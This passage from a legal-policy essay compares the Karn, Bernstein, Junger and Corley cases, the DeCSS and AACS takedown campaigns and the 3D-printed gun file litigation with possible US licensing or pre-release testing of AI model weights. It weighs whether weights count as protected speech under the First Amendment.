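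Karn also claimed that it was irrational to control a disk but exempt a book with the same contents. Richey needed only a reasonable connection between the rule and its purpose, and he found one in Karn's admission that using the printed code took "greater effort and time". He did not decide whether the government could have controlled the book as well.

Karn appealed, but days before the hearing the government moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department under a law that did not bar judicial review. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional questions. Karn applied to Commerce, which also refused to lift export controls on the disk.

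The argument then turned to how hard it was to use the book. Karn had scanned the code for one cipher, Triple DES, to show that it could be done. U.S. government lawyers used his account against him in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1998). They counted five times that he had to correct errors, some made by the scanner and some already in the printed book. The last error took him an hour to find even though he was an expert, and the lawyers argued that most users would not bother.

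They were probably right about most users, but one person who scanned and corrected the code could put it online for everybody else, as the PGP volunteers had done the year before. After that, nobody else would need to scan the printed code.

In February 1999 the case's new judge, Louis Oberdorfer, issued an *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) calling for a hearing on whether the disk and the book differed materially as ways of producing a working encryption program. The January 2000 rules freed publicly available source code before the court could decide. Karn (2000) says in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he let the case be dismissed because he had got everything he wanted in practice. Richey's decision therefore remained the only ruling in the case on the distinction between print and disk. He held that officials could reasonably treat the two differently, but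 he did not find that doing so kept encryption from spreading.

### Printing a model

A large AI model would be far harder to print. A model with two trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. If each page has 72 lines of 64 characters, and each character carries 6 bits, a page holds 3,456 bytes and the model fills about 290 million pages. That is roughly 48,000 times as many as PGP 5.0i, the version the volunteers produced. The model would need more than half a million volumes the size of the PGP books.

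At the volunteers' pace of ten minutes a page, scanning and correcting the printed model would take about 48 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 24,000 people. Modern equipment would be much faster. Denser printing would save paper, but even with a hundred times as much data on each page, the model would fill nearly three million pages. Mixtral, at 94 gigabytes, would take about 27 million pages in the original format.

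Sending the same files electronically over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours for the two-trillion-weight model and less than 13 minutes for Mixtral. The border would hardly slow the transfer, though the recipient would still need hardware able to run the model.

The PGP books gave people a version they could distribute without relying on an illegal export. This got round a legal distinction, and there was no technical barrier to overcome. Earlier versions of PGP had been circulating abroad for years, and version 5.0 was already on the Dutch server. People sometimes give the books too much credit for getting strong encryption out of the United States. Muffett, for example, writes in *The PGPi scanning project* that global access to strong cryptography "would not be where it is today" without the 1997 project.

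For AI models, the loss of the paper route matters mainly to developers who intend to obey the law. Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. could legally publish its full source code in print and expect a working copy to appear in Europe within weeks. A developer refused permission to release its weights would have no practical equivalent, even if the law exempted printed weights. A licensing rule could therefore restrict a law-abiding AI company more than the encryption rules restricted Zimmermann's. It would do little to stop an employee or thief who already had the file and was willing to break the law, since they would need only an internet connection and a couple of hours.

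## Whether publishing code or weights is protected speech

In Karn's case, Judge Richey assumed that source code was speech and still ruled for the government. Appeals courts held that it was speech in cases brought by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, which opponents of restrictions on open-weight models often cite. If publishing weights is speech too, any law against it has to satisfy the First Amendment.

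If weights are speech, a rule requiring testing before release would be a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Governments can more easily defend a penalty imposed after publication, but for weights that comes too late, because nobody can recall the file.

### Bernstein's request to publish Snuffle

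Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described the method in an academic paper and two programs in C, and later added instructions in English that restated the programs almost line by line. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the programs or the instructions. He tried again in July 1993 with five separate requests, and according to EFF's archive of the case, the department answered them all with a single ruling that October. He sued in February 1995.

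Some government lawyers had doubted the rules for years. Bernstein's lawyers obtained internal memos, including a Justice Department letter warning that the system "extends too broadly into an area of protected First Amendment speech".

Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code was speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, this was the first such ruling. She likened source code to mathematical and musical notation, and thought even object code counted as language. In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department,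 so Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In August 1997 Patel struck those down and barred officials from enforcing them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle.

These victories hardly changed what Bernstein could publish. Patel suspended most of her order while the government appealed, so he could post Snuffle but no other program. Two weeks later the appeals court suspended the rest of the order. He had taught cryptography that spring under an agreement with the government that let students download software from a website open only to the university's network. In March the lawyers amended the agreement so that students in a dormitory could use the site.

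### The May 1999 ruling

A Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as written, without waiting for officials to misuse them against him. In an earlier case about permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court had allowed such a challenge if officials had wide discretion and the rules were closely connected to expression.

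The rules gave officials wide discretion, since they set no test more specific than national security and foreign policy. The government promised that officials would not discriminate against particular ideas. Fletcher considered the promise irrelevant, because fear of a licensing official leads people to censor themselves even if the official never abuses the power.

The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. Cryptographers used source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely. They could also compile a colleague's code to test whether the method worked, which helped with peer review.

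The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a machine directly. She also thought the argument was too broad. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she wrote, and that should not let the government license what people say aloud.

The majority found three defects in the rules:

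- They required a licence before publication and applied directly to scientific expression.
- They gave officials unbounded discretion.
- They lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor may hold up speech only for a short, fixed period. A court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor has to go to court and prove that suppression is justified.

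The Commerce Department's open-ended deadlines and limited appeals fell well short of this.

Fletcher called the holding narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and she did not decide how strictly courts should judge the rules apart from their licensing procedure. She also did not find that object code was speech. The order she upheld covered object code only because the court could not have excluded it without rewriting the regulations line by line.

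Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret, not discuss the code. He compared writing the code to building a machine, and he took the exemption for printed books as a sign that the government was targeting working software rather than ideas. He accepted that an academic such as Bernstein might use code to express ideas, and would have let him argue that the rules violated his own rights, but he rejected the challenge to the rules as a whole. Judge Myron Bright, who supplied the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged the force of Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

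### The withdrawal and the end of the case

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May opinion and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case, so the opinion binds no court.

The larger panel never decided the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case ends with the 2003 judgment against him. EFF's summary reports the 1999 victory but omits the opinion's withdrawal,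 which may be one reason people still cite the case as settled law.

Patel's 1996 and 1997 opinions are still in the law reports, but a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges. The case left no binding appellate ruling in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, home to many of the largest American AI developers. Other judges can still adopt Fletcher's reasoning, and several have.

For a developer thinking of suing over a testing rule, how long the case takes may matter more than the legal doctrine. Bernstein first asked for permission to publish his two-page program in 1992. He won in court in 1996, 1997 and 1999, but it took a policy change in 2000 to free publicly available source code. His program was still worth publishing after eight years, but an AI model held back for that long would be obsolete.

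### Junger, Corley and the two levels of scrutiny

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs along with a textbook on computers and the law. The government let him export the book but required a licence for the programs. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that people usually export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". Nelson quoted this decision in his *Bernstein* dissent.

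The Sixth Circuit reversed the district court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". Unlike the one in *Bernstein*, this holding still stands, and it binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export controls. The January 2000 rules had already come out, so the court sent the case back for the district court to consider them.

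The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would turn almost anything into speech, because every object conveys information about itself. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr points out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock.

The government can regulate code even when it is speech, but the justification it needs depends on the law's aim. If a law restricts speech because of what the speech communicates, courts apply strict scrutiny. The law must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test few laws pass. If a law is aimed at something else and burdens speech incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient draft-card test that Richey used in *Karn*. The government then needs only an important interest and does not have to choose the least restrictive rule.

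In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the film studios' case over DeCSS, the Second Circuit cited *Bernstein*, although that opinion had been withdrawn, and agreed that the First Amendment covered the program's source code. It still upheld an order against distributing the code. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted DeCSS's function of unlocking discs and affected communication between programmers only incidentally. Rozenshtein concludes that the slogan "code is speech" overstates these cases, which in his view establish only that being code does not stop something from being speech.

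*Corley* helps a government that wants to restrict weights, but it does not settle whether licensing is allowed. A judge issued the order in that case after a trial about one program. Under a testing rule, every developer would have to ask officials for permission before publishing anything, and Fletcher objected to that kind of arrangement.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

The newest appellate ruling concerns files used mostly to make objects. Defense Distributed publishes designs that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol, with no serial number for the police to trace. It first fought the State Department, which had treated posting the files online as an export, and that dispute ended in a settlement. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who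 is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of their case. The judges described the case as breaking "fresh ground" on the protection of computer code, in an opinion reproduced in the plaintiffs' *Application for Extension* (2026) to the Supreme Court. They agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that the company had to show that its own files were expressive and had "failed to plead any of these indicia of expressiveness", as quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026). In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to Knapp (2026) in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*.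 The plaintiffs then petitioned the Supreme Court, which told New Jersey in September to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

Each side describes the ruling in its own favor. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, says the court confirmed that states may restrict 3D-printed gun files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the ruling to legal technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* gives a more careful reading, that the court ruled on what Defense Distributed had pleaded about these files without deciding that gun files are never speech.

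In the Third Circuit, a plaintiff must show at the outset that the code expresses something, or lose before the government has to justify the law under the First Amendment. According to the petition, other appeals courts treat code as speech first and consider its function later, when they weigh the government's reasons. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer suing in the Third Circuit over model weights would have to explain in its complaint what the weights communicate, and to whom.

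### The case that weights express nothing

None of these courts considered model weights, and legal scholars disagree about how to extend the rulings to them. Rozenshtein argues that weights fall outside the First Amendment in almost all cases. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the list of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, much like object code.

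Rozenshtein considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, since a seismograph's raw output is unreadable too. He replies that people mostly use weights to operate a model and rarely as a description of something. He allows that a person might post weights as a protest against regulation, in which case courts would apply intermediate scrutiny. He also allows that a ban might interfere with a user's right to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He thinks this second exception seldom matters for weights, because most people use models through a company's servers.

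Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extended the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They add that an automated training process, not a human, sets the weights. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as communication when someone intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and publishing weights usually meets neither condition.

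Fletcher's point about peer review is the best answer. Cryptographers learned from Snuffle partly by compiling and testing it, and AI researchers similarly learn from weights by running a model and probing how it works. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check a result is taking part in a scientific exchange. Nelson would say that few people who download a model want to take part in that exchange, and Kerr would say the same of padlocks. Both points are fair for a popular chatbot but weaker for a small experimental model released alongside a paper, so a court might reasonably protect some releases and not others.

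### The case that language models are pure speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that it is a mistake to compare weights with code, which tells a computer what to do. Weights are data the code operates on, and in a language model they represent a vast collection of human writing. Paradis limits the claim to language models. A model trained on protein structures or Go moves would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

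The argument is that the training material is itself speech and that the developer makes editorial judgments in choosing and weighting it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason for that to change when the compiler is training a model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Chinese government also seems to think that models carry ideas, since it vets training data and checks that models follow "core socialist values".

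Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits in a CD, and instrumental music has no literal meaning, but the First Amendment protects both. *AI + 1A*, a paper by Barthold (2026) for the think tank TechFreedom, reaches a similar position by starting from what models produce. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and shape a model's guardrails.

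Playing a CD reproduces a recording that somebody chose to make, whereas running a model produces text that neither its developer nor its user has seen before, and that both may disagree with. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein stress this difference, describing general-purpose models as tools for expression, which get less protection than expression itself. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their sources far more than a compressed file does, but doubts that this matters under existing doctrine.

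*Corley* poses a more serious problem for Paradis's argument. Even if weights contain editorial judgments, a law can target something else, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. A rule against publishing models with that ability would apply equally to the Fox model and the MSNBC model. Courts would probably give such a rule intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley* with a ban on distributing software that unlocks DVDs. Paradis's argument is much stronger against a law that dictates what goes into the training data or which opinions a model may express.

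Some safety tests fall between these cases. Asking an AI agent to break into a practice network tests what it does, but asking a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious tests what its text tells the reader. A developer could argue that a rule based on the model's answer targets content. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reply that courts have long allowed restrictions on very dangerous speech, including speech that helps commit a crime or assists foreign terrorists. That may be enough for a court to uphold the rule, but the government would have to make a stronger case for it than for a rule based on the cyberattack test.

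### Two positions in between

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), by Mark and Scher, examines how the government could license AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI but not the weights. This is nearly the opposite of Paradis's view, which gives algorithms the weaker protection. They also think a licensing system could borrow from systems such as the federal certification of aircraft and the staged approval of drugs, if it respects constitutional limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published the paper as "a starting point for future work", noting that Mark did most of the work and that the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

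Their division between algorithms and weights is based on use, since researchers read algorithms while weights are read by machines. Paradis and Barthold would object that a developer's judgments about training data appear only in the weights. A law that left the algorithms alone but banned the weights of a model whose outputs express unpopular opinions would still be censorship. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that such a law would be censorship, which suggests that the government's purpose matters at least as much as the kind of file it restricts.

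In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because if Congress assumes that weights are not speech and the courts disagree, it could lose the entire system, as the Commerce Department did in Patel's court. The main objection is that deadlines and court hearings give developers more ways to get a dangerous model released, and a mistaken release is permanent. But some protections, such as clear written standards, have little downside and would improve a testing rule even if no court required them.

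### A statute that requires a test before release

Suppose Congress required every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to send the weights to a federal laboratory before publishing them. The laboratory would test whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. If it could do either, an agency could forbid publication.

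Whether the law needed all of the *Freedman* safeguards would depend on whether it targeted content. The 1999 panel applied them without deciding whether the encryption rules did so. Three years later, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in a public park did not need them because it applied regardless of the event's message. Such a system still needed standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions. Courts might not extend a ruling about parks to a ban on publication, so the middle column of this table is the least certain.

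| | Weights are speech and the law targets content | Weights are speech but the law targets capabilities | Weights are not speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the government needs | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | An important interest and a rule no broader than necessary | A rational connection to a legitimate purpose |
| Standards for refusing release | Specific and written down | Specific and written down | Whatever the statute and ordinary administrative law require |
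| Time limit | Short and fixed | Perhaps none, though open-ended delay would be risky | Whatever the statute sets |
| Who must go to court | The agency | Probably the developer | The developer |

In either of the first two columns, a standard such as "consistent with national security" would probably fail, as it did in *Bernstein*. Congress or the agency would have to say which tests count and what result means failure. The federal government's existing review of AI models would do badly under this requirement, because nobody can check an official's decision against an unpublished standard. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

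The time limit would cause the most trouble. *Freedman* dealt with films, and if a censor missed a deadline, a court could still stop later screenings. If the agency missed its deadline and the developer published the weights, a later order would achieve little. The deadline must therefore leave enough time for the tests, and the laboratory needs enough staff to meet it. One workable version would give the agency 60 days to clear the model or ask a judge to block it, and would bar release until the judge ruled, on an expedited schedule. The judge would probably have to hear some evidence in private, since publicly demonstrating that a model can help build a weapon could be dangerous.

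Even a very strict safety test could be constitutional. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a law could constitutionally require developers to withhold a model until they find a way to make it safe, even if nobody yet knows how. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The law would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

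A court applying strict scrutiny would also consider whether the ban works. A developer could argue that blocking its own model protected nobody because a Chinese model with the same abilities was already free to download. Richey refused to consider that kind of argument in *Karn*, but a judge applying strict scrutiny would find it harder to avoid, because a rule that achieves nothing cannot be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The developer could also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as offering the model only through its own servers, although the government could answer that the law already allows this.

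If weights are not speech, most of these requirements disappear. The agency could take longer, and a developer who disagreed would have to sue and show that the decision broke the statute or was unreasonable. Some First Amendment limits would remain. The law could not restrict the research papers and readable source code that developers often publish with a model, which even Rozenshtein regards as protected. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which could be a problem for a duty to publish safety reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may conflict with that limit, and describe California as an early test case.

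This applies only to American law and to what governments do. Hugging Face can refuse to host a model for any reason without violating the First Amendment. The European Union's AI Act restricts the release of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", as Paradis notes, and China vets models for their political content. If an American court struck down a testing rule, American developers would be free to publish their weights, which could then reach users in countries whose own laws would allow such a rule.

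## Removing a file that is already public

A government that fails to stop publication can still try to remove the file by suing the people who post it or pressing websites to delete it. The film industry tried both against DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. Between 1999 and 2004, judges in New York, California and Norway reached three different results in cases about the program. Their rulings record how fast it spread and how many people took it down when lawyers asked.

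### How DeCSS worked

A player needed both the keys on the disc and a key of its own to unscramble a film protected by CSS, the studios' encryption system. Manufacturers got player keys by signing a licence. According to Judge Kaplan's New York ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the licence required them to keep the technology secure and barred them from building players whose digital output people could copy.

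The Norwegian appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *The Norwegian DVD case* that the encryption was weak partly because the export rules had limited CSS to 40-bit keys. Frank Stevenson analysed the cipher in late 1999 and found that it gave only about 16 bits of protection, or 65,536 possibilities. He wrote a program that broke it in less than a second.

DeCSS combined the work of three people. A programmer who called himself "the nomad" worked out the unscrambling method from a software player made by Xing Technology, which had left its key almost unprotected. Derek Fawcus had written code for the check that a player and a disc drive perform before a film will play. Jon Lech Johansen, then 15, added a graphical interface so that people who couldn't program could use it. The program saved an unscrambled film to the hard disk, where the user could copy it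 like any other file.

The courts disagreed about how much harm this could do. An expert for the studios unscrambled *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, compressed it to fit on a CD, and spent about six hours swapping it for *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room. Kaplan saw a clear threat, although the studios conceded they had no direct evidence that any particular person had unscrambled a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. The Norwegian judges noted that an uncompressed film would take about 12 days to transfer over an ISDN line, and concluded that copying was not yet a serious threat in 1999.

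### The first three months

Johansen posted the object code on 6 October 1999. According to Skjæggestad and colleagues, he also posted the source code by mistake and withdrew it the same day. He wanted to keep the source code secret because it would show which player's key the program used, and the industry might then cancel that key. But the programmer Brian Demsky had already downloaded it, and he later wrote a program that found player keys. On 25 October someone posted the source code anonymously to a Linux video mailing list. Stevenson downloaded it that day and later wrote his own program, which needed no player key. By then, deleting every copy of DeCSS would not have made DVDs secure again.

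Lawyers for the studios learned of DeCSS on 25 October. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) reports that in their first campaign, between 4 and 23 November, they sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers. About 25 of the sites came down. Johansen's own site dropped the program around 8 November, but a link to it was back by 11 December. In late December the industry's lawyers told a judge that they had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries. About 93 of those were still up.

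The letter was fairly effective, since more than a third of the sites came down within weeks. But the program was still not hard to find, because so many people had been waiting for it. Programmers on the news site Slashdot had been discussing how to crack CSS since July, and one of them had already advised getting any such code "spread around as widely as possible".

On 27 December the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS, sued every operator it could identify. In protest, people handed out disks and leaflets at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts, and ran contests for new ways to spread it.

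### The New York injunction

In January 2000, eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* and had put DeCSS on its website. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American anti-circumvention law of 1998. *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc* (Illston, 2004) explains that the law bans offering a tool to the public if its main purpose is to break the lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking the lock. The studios did not have to prove that anyone had used DeCSS to pirate a film.

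Kaplan ordered Corley to stop posting the program while the case continued. Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that offered it, and urged his readers to put up more copies. By July his list had grown to nearly five hundred links.

After a six-day trial, Kaplan banned the links as well. He worried that people would stop linking freely if they could be liable for whatever was on the other site, so he required the studios to show by clear and convincing evidence that whoever posted a link knew the program was on the other site, knew it was illegal to offer, and linked to it to spread it. Kaplan found that Corley met all three conditions, because he had first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free films and later kept the links up to spread the program and defeat the court's first order.

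Corley's lawyers argued that an injunction would be useless because DeCSS was already everywhere. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but answered that if the argument worked, anyone facing an injunction would rush to get others to post the file too. He also thought a popular site did harm every day it offered DeCSS, because visitors who did not yet have the program could get it there. He said a court can likewise forbid a man to set fire to a pasture that a wildfire is already approaching.

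On this reasoning, the injunction had the modest aim of closing one busy source. It succeeded, because DeCSS disappeared from the *2600* site. Kaplan's final order covered only Corley, his company, and people who worked with them and knew about the order, so it required nothing of the operators of the other five hundred or so sites. After rejecting Corley's free speech arguments, the Second Circuit upheld the order on 28 November 2001, according to the chronology of the case at Harvard's Berkman Center.

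### The California trade-secret case

DVD CCA had based its own suit on trade secret law instead. It argued that the makers of DeCSS had obtained the secret, CSS, improperly by breaking the terms of Xing's licence, and that people who republished the program were exposing it. One of the defendants was Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had read about DeCSS on Slashdot and thought other Linux users would find it helpful.

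In January 2000 a trial judge ordered the defendants to take the program down, but he did not forbid links. He feared that without the order, anyone who stole a secret could destroy it for good by posting it quickly and widely. An appeals court overturned the order on free speech grounds. In 2003 the California Supreme Court disagreed. It ruled that the order was constitutional if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether it did.

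In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal held that the evidence did not justify the order against Bunner. If DeCSS was already common knowledge when he posted it, he had not disclosed a trade secret. Even if it became common knowledge later, there was no secret left to protect if that happened before the judge issued the order. DVD CCA could not show when Bunner had posted the program, and his name was not on the list of people who received letters in November. The evidence showed that the people most interested in the program could already get it by the day DVD CCA sued. DVD CCA had tried to drop the case before this ruling, but the judges went ahead because the question was likely to come up again.

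Under the court's reasoning, a secret posted online might survive if it appeared somewhere obscure or only briefly, so that competitors never learned of it. The person who first stole it might still owe damages.

Kaplan and the California judges quoted the same sentence from a 1995 ruling, in which a judge said he was troubled that any internet user could destroy valuable property by posting it. Kaplan treated this as a reason to act, while the California judges shared the concern but found nothing in trade-secret law that let them help. The results differed because the DMCA bans offering an unlocking tool no matter how many people already have it, but a trade secret loses its protection once enough people know it.

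The same difference would matter for AI models. If a developer's unreleased weights leaked, its only claim against strangers who reposted them might be under trade-secret law, and that claim would weaken with every copy. If Congress banned the distribution of certain models, the ban would still apply after a million downloads, although it might no longer achieve much.

### Johansen's acquittals

In Norway, the economic crime police, Økokrim, prosecuted Johansen after the studios' trade association and DVD CCA complained. Økokrim charged him with breaking into protected data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The courts acquitted him in January 2003 and again on appeal that December. EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reports that the prosecutors gave up the case on 5 January 2004.

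Skjæggestad and the other judges ruled unanimously that Johansen had a right to watch the discs he had bought. Norwegian copyright law also let people copy published works for private use, and the judges thought this should cover DVDs because the discs scratch easily. Small print on the cover could not take that right away. The prosecutors also said that the nomad had worked from a pirated copy of Xing's player, but the judges found this unproven, and Johansen had not heard of it until a month after he released DeCSS.

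The judges did not consider Johansen an accomplice just because some users of DeCSS might have been pirates. They compared him to people who sell weapons or medicines, which also have lawful uses. They accepted that he wanted to help build a DVD player for Linux, and found no evidence that anyone had used his program on illegally obtained films.

Corley therefore could not offer DeCSS on his website in New York, but one of its authors had committed no crime by publishing it in Norway. Anyone in the United States could download a copy from abroad, so the studios would have needed a ruling like the one in New York in every country where someone was willing to host the program.

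### Protest copies

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the code in an online "Gallery of CSS Descramblers". They included a song, a dramatic reading, a picture, a translation into plain English, and a greeting card (Salon, 2000). Touretzky wanted to show that a court could not sensibly ban the program while allowing a description of it, and he testified at Corley's trial that both convey the same ideas. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing, but noted Touretzky's candid admission that it meant the order was either too broad or too narrow.

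In February 2001 the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade association, asked Touretzky's internet provider to remove the site, according to Tech Insider's *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*. The complaint gave only the address of his home page. In *Response to MPA Threat Letter*, Touretzky (2001) asked which files it meant and pointed out that the gallery had the code in several dozen forms.

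Less confident people gave in. The press notice *Professor Ordered to Remove DVD Software* describes how the University of North Carolina told Gregory Newby, an assistant professor there, to take down DVD software after a letter from the same association. Newby said that an untenured academic had little support for resisting that sort of pressure.

DeCSS would have spread widely even without the legal threats, though it is hard to tell how much they added. Wired News was reporting on the program in the first days of November 1999, when the lawyers had barely begun to send letters, and an eager audience existed well before that. The lawsuit clearly inspired the T-shirts and the contests.

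### The AACS key

A dispute in 2007 gives better evidence that a ban can draw attention to a file. High-definition discs used a newer lock called AACS. In February someone extracted one of its keys, a number only 16 bytes long, and posted it online. *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that a few websites carried the key for months without much trouble. In April the companies behind AACS began sending letters demanding its removal.

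The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) describes what happened next. Few people noticed the letters until the news reached Digg, a site where users voted on stories. Digg deleted posts about the key on its lawyers' advice and explained this to its readers on 1 May. The readers then filled the front page with the key. At nine that evening, Digg's founder announced that the company would stop deleting it and accept the consequences. A musician set the key to a tune, and people played his recording more than 45,000 times.

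Zuckerman (2007) searched Google for the key on 2 May and found 320,000 web pages, and a student project at Stanford University (2007) later reported more than 1.24 million. Search engine counts are rough, and many of these pages were jokes or news reports. Even so, the key had already been online for over two months with little notice, so the letters and Digg's deletions are the obvious explanation for the jump.

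Few of the people who posted the key could have copied a film with it, because that took special software and some technical skill. The Tech said the wider publication might not pose a serious threat to the studios. The letters made the key famous, but nobody showed that they increased piracy.

AACS also had a technical defence. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that the studios could make new discs that no longer worked with a leaked key. This process took months, partly because player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice, and it did not protect discs already sold. The first new discs were due in shops in late May. Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton blog that published the post, reported that the old keys failed on them. But days before the release, a company in Antigua called SlySoft updated its copying software with a key from a different player, which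 unlocked the new discs too.

### Products that left the market

The studios did much better against companies that sold DVD-copying software. One of these companies, 321 Studios, began selling DVD Copy Plus in 2001 and DVD-X COPY in 2002. DVD Copy Plus was largely an instruction guide bundled with two programs that anyone could download for free. DVD-X COPY used publicly known code to unscramble the disc. In April 2002 the company asked a federal court to declare both products lawful.

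Judge Illston ruled for the studios in 2004. 321 Studios argued that CSS was not effective, as the DMCA required, because anyone could find its keys. Illston accepted that the keys and method were "broadly available on the Internet", but replied that a deadbolt is still a lock even if burglars can buy skeleton keys. She said a measure is effective under the statute if it limits access in the ordinary course of its operation, even if an expert could easily break it.

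Three federal courts issued injunctions against 321 Studios in 2004, and the company closed that year, according to TV Technology's *321 Studios, the DVD-copying software maker, shuts down*. The Associated Press reported that in August the company agreed to stop selling DVD-copying software anywhere in the world (News On 6, 2004).

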